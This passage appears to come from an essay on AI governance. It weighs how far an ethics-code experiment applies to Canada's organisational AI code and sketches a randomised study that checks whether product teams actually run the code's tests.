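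The experiment applies only partly to AI codes. It tested a professional code for individuals, and the comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics. Canada's code is for organisations, which can change budgets, job descriptions and launch procedures as well as what their staff read. But the result is a good reason to doubt that a company can keep its promises just by emailing the code to its engineers. In a more closely matched study, researchers would give the code to all of a company's product teams, and give a random half of them a deadline for each measure and a named person responsible for it. After six months, they could check how many of the code's tests the teams had run, instead of asking people what they would do.
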